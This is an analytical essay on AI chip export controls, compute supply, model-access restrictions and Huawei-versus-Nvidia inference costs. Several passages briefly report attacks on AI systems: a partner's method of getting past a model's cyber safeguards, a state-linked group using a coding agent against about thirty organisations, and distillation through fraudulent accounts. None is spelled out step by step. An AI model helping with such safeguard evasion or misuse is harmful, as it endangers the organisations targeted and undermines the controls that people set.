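Economists call supply inelastic when a higher price produces little extra output. Suppose chipmakers can produce only eight chips this year, whatever the price, and that without Chinese buyers six would go to American customers and two to customers in allied countries. If Chinese companies outbid the others for four, and the others lose chips in proportion, Americans get three and the allies get one. CNAS reported in May 2026 that AI companies wanted to expand their computing power faster than supply chains allowed, and that chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint.

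A rich buyer can get chips during a shortage by outbidding others, but export controls prevent the buyers they target from doing this. A targeted state could try to build its own chip industry, but it would need lithography machines and memory, which the same few countries also control.

The limit on chip supply applies to a given year, however. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, forecast that output of American-designed AI chips would grow by almost 90 per cent from 2025 to 2026. High prices help to pay for such growth, so supply that barely responds to price this year can respond much more over five years. Money also attracts smugglers, who get chips past export controls. The argument that chip supply decides who can field advanced AI is strongest when an actor wants a great many chips soon and the controls hold.

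### The newest chips, powerful chips or many chips

People who say that chips decide who can field advanced AI can mean that an actor needs the newest generation of hardware, individually powerful chips, or a large amount of total computing power across all its chips. Only the last claim is well supported.

Khan's brief counted every node from 16 nanometres down as state of the art, not only the newest. In 2020 that meant four generations of technology, up to five years old. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, although the newer Blackwell was already on sale. It also reports that developers had typically trained frontier models on a generation for about four years. A new generation of chips is not always made on a new node, since TSMC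 makes both Hopper and Blackwell with its 4-nanometre process.

IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s, the best Hopper chips, would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster. That assumes training in 8-bit numbers, which both generations support. Only Blackwell also supports 4-bit numbers, and if developers learn to train frontier models with them, the H200 will give only about a fifth as much computation per dollar as Blackwell. Much older chips are far worse value in any format. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. A rich developer could therefore tolerate being one generation behind, but would have serious difficulty if it were four or five behind.

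How powerful each chip has to be depends on how well weaker chips work together. In October 2025, the American government was considering sales to China of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with half the performance of the B300. That month, Adamson, Khan and colleagues argued in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that a single chip's performance matters little, because developers train models on large clusters and can use more chips if each one is weaker. If so, the important factors are performance per dollar and the number of chips for sale.

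One calculation compares a B300 cluster with a B30A cluster that has equal peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The B30A cluster needs two eight-chip servers to replace each B300 server.

- Servers: a B30A server would cost about 55 per cent as much as a B300 server, so two cost 1.1 times as much.
- Network: its cost grows with the number of chips, so it doubles.
- Energy: a B300 server draws about 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers use about 0.8 times as much.

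In a B300 cluster, servers make up 71 per cent of the cost, the network 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent. Hence

relative cost = 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24,

which IFP rounds to a premium of about 20 per cent. The weaker the chip, the more of them the network has to connect, and the network is responsible for most of the premium. So performance per chip does matter, though here only as a cost that a government could easily subsidise.

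The B30A was a rumoured product, so IFP had to infer its server price and power use from the H20. IFP also defined equal performance by peak speed, which developers never reach, and assumed that both clusters would fall short of it by similar amounts. That assumption is reasonable for two chips of the same design, but would be less so for Huawei's chips, because IFP notes that their software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

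This leaves aggregate compute. IFP projected that American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and that Chinese production would be equivalent to 167,000. If American buyers took three quarters of the American output and China got none, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If 4 per cent of American output were smuggled to China, the ratio would fall to about 12. If Chinese companies instead bought B30As amounting to 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned production, it would fall to 4.0, or to 3.3 if chipmakers could not raise output to meet the extra demand.

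These projections come from an organisation that favours strict controls, and they rest on analysts' estimates of secretive industries. But the reasoning is sound. IFP agrees with Kumar that China can get by with weaker chips if it has enough of them, and that it can afford them, but they disagree about whether it can get enough.

### How American rules turned the view into thresholds

The American rules began with limits on the individual chip because officials can look up a chip's specifications, but they can't check a buyer's total compute at the border.

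In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, began to require licences for sales to China of chips that crossed limits on both processing performance and the speed of communication with other chips. Processing performance is now measured as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The performance limit was 4,800, just below the A100's score of about 5,000. An H100 scores about 15,800. BIS also restricted chipmaking tools, and IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* records that Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in May and June 2023.

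By October 2023, Nvidia had released the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. That month BIS dropped the communication test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, and BIS set further limits for some weaker chips. The density test was meant to stop buyers from building large systems from many small, efficient chips, a substitution that IFP later described. In December 2024 BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

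In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended export licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies kept nearly free access, countries such as China remained shut out, and most others faced caps on the total computing power they could import. The United States used these caps to try to control aggregate compute directly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

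In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. According to IFP, the reviewing agencies have to assess whether a Chinese order would divert chips from American customers, and refuse the licence if it would. The H200's TPP is almost ten times the 1,600 threshold, so a chip far above the limit can now be approved for sale.

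### Chips designed to fall just under the line

Critics object that chip designers can use a threshold as a design target. Nvidia's record supports this objection. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on it. When BIS restricted the H800 too, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

But the two chips were not equally good ways round the rules. IFP describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, so a developer would need about six H20s for each H200. In 2025 a server with eight H20s cost around $150,000 and drew 4.2 kilowatts, while one with eight H200s cost $400,000 to $500,000 and drew 10.2. For the same arithmetic speed, the H20 servers would cost about twice as much, the network six times and the energy 2.5 times. With the weights that IFP used for the B30A,

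relative cost = 0.71 × 2 + 0.19 × 6 + 0.10 × 2.5 = 2.8.

This rough figure suggests that the second set of thresholds nearly tripled the cost of a training cluster built from legal chips. A developer can still pay that premium, as Tencent reportedly did when it trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. Defenders of thresholds can fairly answer that a chip just under the threshold is a success for the controls if the threshold measures the right thing.

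The TPP limit didn't effectively restrict chips for running models, because TPP measures arithmetic, while the speed at which a model writes text depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory without raising its TPP, and IFP says the chip outperforms the banned H100 at running models. BIS could add a limit on bandwidth, but designers would then look for another feature the rules don't limit.

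A threshold also restricts what each chip can do without limiting how many compliant chips a buyer may have, and better measurement won't fix that. A buyer that can pay 2.8 times as much and find six times as many chips reaches the same total compute. The diffusion rule's caps would have addressed this for many countries, but not for China, which faced a ban instead of a cap. In 2025 the American government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, although the chip was below the published thresholds, and then approved only limited quantities.

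## The case that permission decides

A third view is that permission matters most in determining who can field advanced AI. A government or company can withhold hardware even from an actor with the money to buy it. The American government did this in 2025 when it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell and Chinese companies wanted to buy. In 2026, governments and companies began to withhold models as well as chips.

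### Countries that cannot build their own

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply this view to whole countries in *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August draft that has not been peer reviewed. A country whose attackers use the best models needs comparable ones to defend its networks. Companies in the United States and China make all fifty of the top-ranked models, and the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, so nearly every other country has to rent access. A model owner's home government can cut off that access within days. A dependent country could end its dependence only by training its own frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski see no third country on a credible path to doing so.

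Much of this last step depends on cost. Since 2020, the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the assumed normal size in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts. So permission matters for most countries because they can't afford to do without it.

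The United Arab Emirates is a better test because it has the money. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, enough for roughly 30 to 50 such clusters. It still had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China before the United States would agree to a large AI campus there. The Emirates eventually got its chips, but cost per task doesn't include the foreign policy concessions it made to get them.

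### From controlling weights to controlling access

The United States had tried to control models once before. The diffusion rule of January 2025, best known for its caps on chips, also required licences to export the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models. The requirement covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule exempted open-weight models and let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

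A control on weights stops a foreign buyer from running its own copy of a model. It doesn't affect a customer who uses the model over the internet, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this kind of use too.

On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small number of partners for defensive computer security. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Later that month, the company explained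 that it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the Commerce Department's order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds its legal basis plausible but unsettled. Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

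The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government did not publish its letter.

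On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change. But Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its other partners, at home and abroad. So on 1 July foreign customers regained access only to Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards.

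For nearly three weeks, foreign companies could not have bought access to either model at any price. By the test in the first section, the cost view was false for those customers during that time. But they could still use the next best models, which limited their loss.

Anthropic also accepted conditions that affect the cost of a task. It added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. If such a filter lowered the success rate in the worked example from 50 to 45 per cent, a completed task on the new chip would cost $11.50 instead of $10.35. Conditions on permission can therefore raise the cost of a completed task even when the price per token stays the same.

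Woodward and Rogoyski do not think June was an exception, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process in which the government previews the most capable models before release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month after the government asked it to. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. That seems a fair description of those weeks, but one order and one request are weak evidence of a lasting system.

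### Companies that choose their customers

Companies also restrict their models without being ordered to. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected partners before the government stepped in, and it had fitted Fable 5 with filters that block potentially harmful cyber requests. Anthropic says it set the filters to also block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

This kind of refusal applies to particular tasks. An ordinary customer with Fable 5 and a selected partner with Mythos 5 could probably translate a contract equally well. But for cyber work that older models can't do, the ordinary customer has almost no chance of success, by design. That makes the cost per completed task practically infinite, even though the model can do the work and the chips are running.

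### Distillation, a saving that depends on access

A company that owns a strong model also has some control over what it costs others to develop theirs. Distillation uses a stronger model's answers as training examples, which lowers the development cost, F, by sparing the developer part of the expensive work of creating good examples. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can distill a rival's model only as long as it can get that model's answers.

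In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation.

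A developer of large models could probably have afforded the answers. If each of the 200 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $20 per million tokens (both figures are invented), they would have cost $8 million. But Anthropic does not allow such use and restricts access by region, which would explain the false accounts.

In late 2026, most of the barriers to distillation were technical. Anthropic and OpenAI detected and blocked suspicious use of their own models. In October, Anthropic also stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). These measures cover direct requests to the companies. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that they are less effective against a developer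 who buys other people's conversations with the models.

There was less progress on the law. By mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

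The technical measures seem to have had some effect. Unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards were one reason Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The sources said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Refusals by two companies are much less effective if developers can still distill similar models from two others. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, which it claims matches models about three to four times its size.

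Distillation also helps with only part of developing a model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that it mostly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. The long computation before post-training needs chips, and Chan expects the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad to have a major impact on that earlier stage. A developer without access to American models would release its updates later and at greater cost, but it could still train models.

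### When the buyer's government refuses

The buyer's government can also refuse permission. In 2025 Beijing ordered data centres that receive state funds to use domestic chips, and it later blocked imports of H200s that Washington had cleared for sale. In both cases, companies had to give up hardware they had been willing to buy.

Whether this counts against the cost view depends on whether the actor is the Chinese state or a Chinese company. Nobody blocked the state, which chose to pay more now for a chip industry that other countries can't cut off. Kumar expected China to accept such extra costs. A Chinese company, however, had the money and a willing seller, but its own government stopped the purchase.

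The company may not be able to make up for the refusal by paying more for domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing capacity for training. If Chinese factories already sell everything they can make, each H200 that Beijing turns away reduces how much computing Chinese companies can do that year. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, and China's industry to become less vulnerable over time.

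### How far money gets round a refusal

Critics of the permission view reply that a refusal only raises the price, because a determined buyer can turn to smugglers, intermediaries or open-weight models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that buyers will get round any single point of control. History supports the critics over decades. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up most of the restrictions by 2000, after the knowledge had spread. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems because the United States could deny them GPS signals.

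Smuggling works for chips because a chip keeps working after delivery. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, so a smuggler would have to steal a copy of the weights. Using an intermediary is more practical. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's commercial coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. But an ordinary account only gives access to the ordinary version of the model. To reach the full cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, an intermediary would have to deceive or recruit one of the approved users. That may have happened already. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

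The best substitute is an open-weight model, which no government can switch off once someone has downloaded it. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests of Kimi K3, the most capable such model in July 2026, by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker with K3 would need about ten attempts for each success instead of about one and a half. The extra attempts cost more, but anyone with the hardware can run them, so on this task the critics are right.

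In another test, models had to produce working attacks on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. The leading closed models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, in an average of 20 cases. K3 never did, though its true success rate may not be zero. If the cases were equally hard and independent, a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. At a 7 per cent success rate, K3 would need about 14 attempts for each success, compared with two for the closed models. If its true rate is zero, success would require a better model.

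The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards off, so the comparison is with what approved users might get, and ordinary customers would do worse. For this capability, a refusal in the summer of 2026 excluded people who were ready to pay, at least until someone released a better open model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which criticises the June order, concedes that controls can buy time. The value of that time depends on the task. A company that wants cheaper software can wait a few months with little harm, but a government trying to find the flaws in its power grid before an attacker does may not be able to.

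## Whether older chips can run advanced models at a competitive cost

An actor can run a downloaded open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it still needs chips. If other states won't sell it the best ones, it may have to use an earlier generation, such as Nvidia's Hopper, or new chips that a domestic factory makes on an older process node. For example, Chinese factories make Huawei's new Ascend 950DT with 7-nanometre-class technology, whereas TSMC uses a 4-nanometre process for Nvidia's Blackwell.

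Outsiders could only estimate how far such chips lagged until DeepSeek published measurements in December 2026. That August, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimated that one B300, a Blackwell chip, could do roughly as much inference as three to five Ascend chips. This was consistent with the four-to-one rule of thumb given by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

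### DeepSeek's measurements

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with about two hours of data from live use. The website Freedom Bunker gives the fullest account, and the main figures also appear in World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. DeepSeek compared the Huawei cards (boards that each hold a chip and its memory) with an Nvidia system that it identified only as Blackwell. The Chinese financial press took it to be a B200 or GB200-class system.

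The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. But each new message in a long conversation includes the whole history, and DeepSeek stores its earlier work on that history in a cache. The cache covered 97 per cent of the input, which left roughly 3,000 new tokens per request.

Each Ascend card earned $17.60 an hour and each Blackwell card $47.50. In decode, when the model writes its answer, the Ascend card produced 42 per cent as many tokens as the Blackwell card. In prefill, when the model reads the input, it processed about a third as many, 26,030 a second against 77,740, according to the technology site TecnoAndroid. The first token of an answer arrived after 277 milliseconds on the Ascend and 205 on the Blackwell, a difference few users would notice. After that, each answer on the Ascend appeared at 138 tokens a second, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*,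 which is about 100 words a second and much faster than anyone reads.

DeepSeek calculated the revenue figure by applying its off-peak prices to the tokens a card handled in an hour, which gave 118 yuan for the Ascend, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Customers pay the same price for a token whichever card processes it, so revenue here is a count of tokens weighted by price. If both systems had the same mix of requests, the ratio of their revenues is also the ratio of work done.

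The numbers are at least consistent with one another. Blackwell was 2.99 times as fast in prefill and 2.38 times as fast in decode, and it earned 2.70 times as much. That is what one would expect if the Blackwell cards spent 52 per cent of their time on prefill and 48 per cent on decode:

0.52 × 2.99 + 0.48 × 2.38 = 2.70.

### Why writing suffers less than reading

The Ascend does relatively well in decode, the stage when a model writes its output, because decode speed depends mostly on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA. At one byte per parameter, a chip has to fetch 13 gigabytes to write one token for one user. The 950DT can fetch 4 terabytes a second and do 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. Fetching the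 parameters therefore takes 3.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.025 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle over 99 per cent of the time.

In prefill, the chip can process thousands of tokens together and fetch each parameter once for all of them. If a user sent 98,000 new tokens, the arithmetic would take at least 2.5 seconds, while fetching all 284 billion parameters once would take 0.07 seconds. Now the memory waits for the arithmetic. (This treats the system as a single chip and ignores some of the work, but the contrast is so large that a more careful calculation would not remove it.)

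Operators reduce the waiting in decode by generating text for many users at once, because one fetch of the parameters can then serve them all. But the chip still has to fetch each conversation's stored history separately, so memory bandwidth usually remains the main limit.

According to TecnoAndroid, the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a GB200 but only about 17 per cent of its arithmetic speed. Its relative decode speed of 42 per cent is close to the bandwidth ratio. Its relative prefill speed of 33 per cent is harder to explain, because it is about twice the arithmetic ratio. Perhaps something other than arithmetic slowed the Nvidia cards, or perhaps DeepSeek had tuned its Huawei code more carefully than its Nvidia code. If DeepSeek had done so, the comparison overstates the Ascend's relative performance.

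Tuning made a large difference. TecnoAndroid reports that each Ascend card's output rose from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800 after DeepSeek's latest improvements. V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects a few of its many parts, called experts, to process each token. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 cards instead of 32, so each card holds fewer parameters and each fetch of those parameters serves more users. The cards have to exchange results constantly, so this works only because Huawei's links between them are fast.

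AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4. Its chips ran the model poorly at first, but engineers raised their performance more than a hundredfold within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. Early test results for a less common chip can therefore depend more on the software than on the hardware, so estimates from before December were probably too pessimistic about Huawei.

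TecnoAndroid also gives a less favourable figure for decode, where the Ascend generates only about 30 per cent as many tokens as a GB200 when both cards have to respond equally fast. An operator can raise a card's total output by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer for every token. The Ascend is therefore a better substitute for the GB200 in overnight batch work than in a service whose customers pay for speed.

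Nvidia's H20 shows how much a chip's performance can differ between reading a prompt and writing a response. It has about a sixth of the arithmetic speed of the banned H100, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the usual H100, so it should write tokens about 20 per cent faster. Its larger memory also leaves more room for users' conversations.

This supports IFP's statement that the H20 outperforms the H100 at running models, but only for work that consists almost entirely of writing. Suppose that prefill takes six times as long on the H20 and decode takes 16 per cent less time. If an H100 spent 10 per cent of its time on prefill and 90 per cent on decode, an H20 would need

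0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 0.84 = 1.36

times as long for the same work. The H20 comes out ahead only if the H100 would spend more than about 97 per cent of its time writing.

An operator can avoid this problem by running prefill on other chips and using H20s only for decode. Huawei sells a pair of chips for this arrangement. The 950PR processes the user's request and the 950DT generates the response, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, which carries a Reuters report from September. The 950PR costs about a third as much as the 950DT, so an operator who used it for all the prefill might do better per dollar than DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT suggest.

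### Whether better design can replace a newer process

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, argues that a chip specialised for AI could match Nvidia's H100 even if it were made on a 12-nanometre process, which the article counts as two generations behind.

The article begins by estimating how much a newer process helps. It divides a program's running time into a share b that depends on memory bandwidth, a share c that depends on arithmetic, and a share l lost to delays, such as waiting for small pieces of data. If a new process speeds up these parts by factors of S_b, S_c and S_l, then

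total speed-up = 1 / (b/S_b + c/S_c + l/S_l).

Take a move from 12 to 3 nanometres. Memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the processor's node, so S_b is 1. The new chip fits 6.7 times as much circuitry into the same area and runs it 2.2 times as fast, which makes S_c about 14.5. For delays, a middle assumption gives 2.6. With the shares that the article uses for language models, the result is

1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9.

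Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, but the whole program runs less than three times as fast because it still waits for memory. The traditional reading of Moore's law would suggest a factor of eight.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that arithmetic takes up 64 per cent of the time, a figure that comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018. If arithmetic took up 90 per cent and memory the other 10, the same formula would give a speed-up of 6.2. The estimate is therefore much more reassuring for decode than for prefill or training.

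The second part of the article describes a chip called Galileo, which leaves out circuits that graphics processors need but AI does not, and moves data around the chip more efficiently. In simulations on a standard set of AI programs, a 12-nanometre Galileo was 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, but it was slower at training BERT because the H100 can switch to 8-bit numbers.

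These results are hard to apply to current models. Galileo existed only in simulation and was tested on small programs for tasks like classifying images and recognising speech. The larger version has 32 gigabytes of memory, so V4-Flash would need at least nine of them just to hold its parameters, compared with two 950DTs. Software is also a significant hurdle for any new design, according to the article.

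The comparison is also flawed because it sets a specialised chip made on an old process against a more general chip made on a new one, and a company with access to the new process can specialise too. Good design could help an actor with old factories catch up with the chips Nvidia sells now. But by the article's estimate, a rival using equally good design at 5 nanometres would still be up to 2.6 times as fast.

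Makers of chips that rely on memory instead of arithmetic still depend on foreign suppliers, because American export controls also cover high-bandwidth memory. Mint reports that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it on the grey market, typically at several times the price buyers pay elsewhere.

### What the cards cost

Expensive memory has pushed up the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. By September, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan per card, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier, according to Mint's sources. Kurschat (2026), in *Huawei-Aktie*, converts this to about $37,300, puts the increase at about 60 per cent in three months, and cites a Bloomberg source who said the card now cost about as much as Nvidia's B200. Older chips have risen in price too. Huawei's previous-generation 910C went from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

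DeepSeek may pay much less for the cards than other customers. It plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), though Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per card, compared with $6.0 billion at the September price. The lower estimate is weak evidence, because AsiaAI.FYI doesn't say who made it and uses AI to draft its summaries. But Huawei could plausibly give its most prominent customer a large discount, and Deutsche Bank also thinks DeepSeek pays less than its peers.

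To compare value for money, divide each card's hourly revenue by its price. Blackwell's lead per dollar is then

(47.5 / 17.6) × (price of the Ascend card / price of the Blackwell card).

Freedom Bunker describes a calculation in which X users assumed a Blackwell card costs $50,000. The table uses that price in every row except the first. The $23,300 figure is the Ascend's price before the 60 per cent increase.

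| Ascend price | Blackwell price | Ascend revenue per hour, per $1,000 of card | Blackwell revenue per hour, per $1,000 of card | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $37,300 | $37,300 | $0.47 | $1.27 | Blackwell, 2.7 times |
| $37,300 | $50,000 | $0.47 | $0.95 | Blackwell, 2.0 times |
| $23,300 | $50,000 | $0.76 | $0.95 | Blackwell, 1.3 times |
| $16,000 | $50,000 | $1.10 | $0.95 | Ascend, 1.2 times |

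The price a buyer pays can reverse the ranking, even with the same hardware and software. Huawei's Ascend breaks even with a $50,000 Blackwell card at about $18,500. At $37,300, the Ascend would be the better buy if a Blackwell card cost more than about $101,000. Export controls can make the Ascend competitive by raising the price of Blackwell cards, since buyers under those controls may have to get them from smugglers.

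The table leaves out networking, and this matters because an operator needs 2.7 Ascend cards to replace each Blackwell card. Suppose that servers, network and energy have the same shares of the cost as in IFP's Blackwell training cluster, that server prices follow card prices, that connecting a card costs the same for both makes, and that both use equal energy for equal work. At $16,000 per Ascend card,

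relative cost = 0.71 × 0.86 + 0.19 × 2.7 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.22.

The Huawei system would then cost 22 per cent more than the Nvidia one, and the Ascend's slight lead would disappear. The assumption about energy probably favours Huawei. But Kurschat notes that card prices vary with extras such as networking, so the $16,000 might already include some of the networking.

### What the two hours of data leave out

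Nobody outside DeepSeek has checked its figures. The company also has an interest in the result because it and Huawei designed the system that links the cards, according to UDN's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力*. And two hours may not be typical of a whole week, which includes breakdowns and nights with little demand.

DeepSeek published no figures for power use, but electricity adds little to the cost. Even if an Ascend card and its cooling drew 3 kilowatts, an assumed figure that is probably high, electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour would cost $0.24 an hour, a little over 1 per cent of the card's revenue. Power would matter more to an operator whose site can't get enough electricity to run 2.7 times as many cards.

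The high cache hit rate helps the Ascend by letting it skip most of prefill, the phase in which it is weakest, but the help may be modest. Without a cache, prefill would take up nearly all the time, and Blackwell's lead per card would rise from 2.7 to about 3.0, assuming the published prefill speeds count only new tokens.

The data also cover only one fairly small model, V4-Flash, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, nearly four times as many as V4-Flash, and has 1.6 trillion in total. DeepSeek says a shortage of high-end computing power limits its V4-Pro service. It expects to cut the price substantially once Huawei's new systems arrive in volume, so it evidently believes they can run the model economically. However, it has not yet published comparable measurements.

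Nvidia claims that on V4-Pro, its system of 72 linked GB200 chips does 30 times as much work per watt as the older H200 when each user receives over 150 tokens a second. Nvidia wants to sell the newer system, and it chose a speed at which older chips perform poorly. But if the claim is even partly right, older hardware can fall much further behind on a large model with fast responses than on V4.1 Flash. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports a comparison of published test results that puts the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200 and at 30 to 40 per cent of a B200, which implies that the H200 is at perhaps a third of a B200. The difference between a third and a thirtieth probably has more to do with the model and the required speed than with the chips, though one figure is per chip and the other per watt.

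Other operators may also get less performance from the same cards. DeepSeek's public code contains the core programs for running the model, but not the system that manages its cache or the schedulers that divide work between prefill and decode. An operator would have to write or buy these. DeepSeek also designed V4.1 Flash with Huawei's hardware in mind, so a ministry or company that wanted to run a different open-weight model would have to do much of the tuning itself.

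### Margins, prices and the cost of a task

Deutsche Bank analyst Tenny Song estimated from DeepSeek's data that the company could earn a gross margin of about 80 per cent by selling access to V4.1 Flash on the 950DT. This implies costs of about $3.50 per card-hour. A $37,300 card costs $1.52 an hour over the worked example's lifetime of 24,528 working hours, which leaves about $2 an hour for servers, networking, power and buildings. The estimate is therefore plausible if the cards stay as busy as they were in those two hours.

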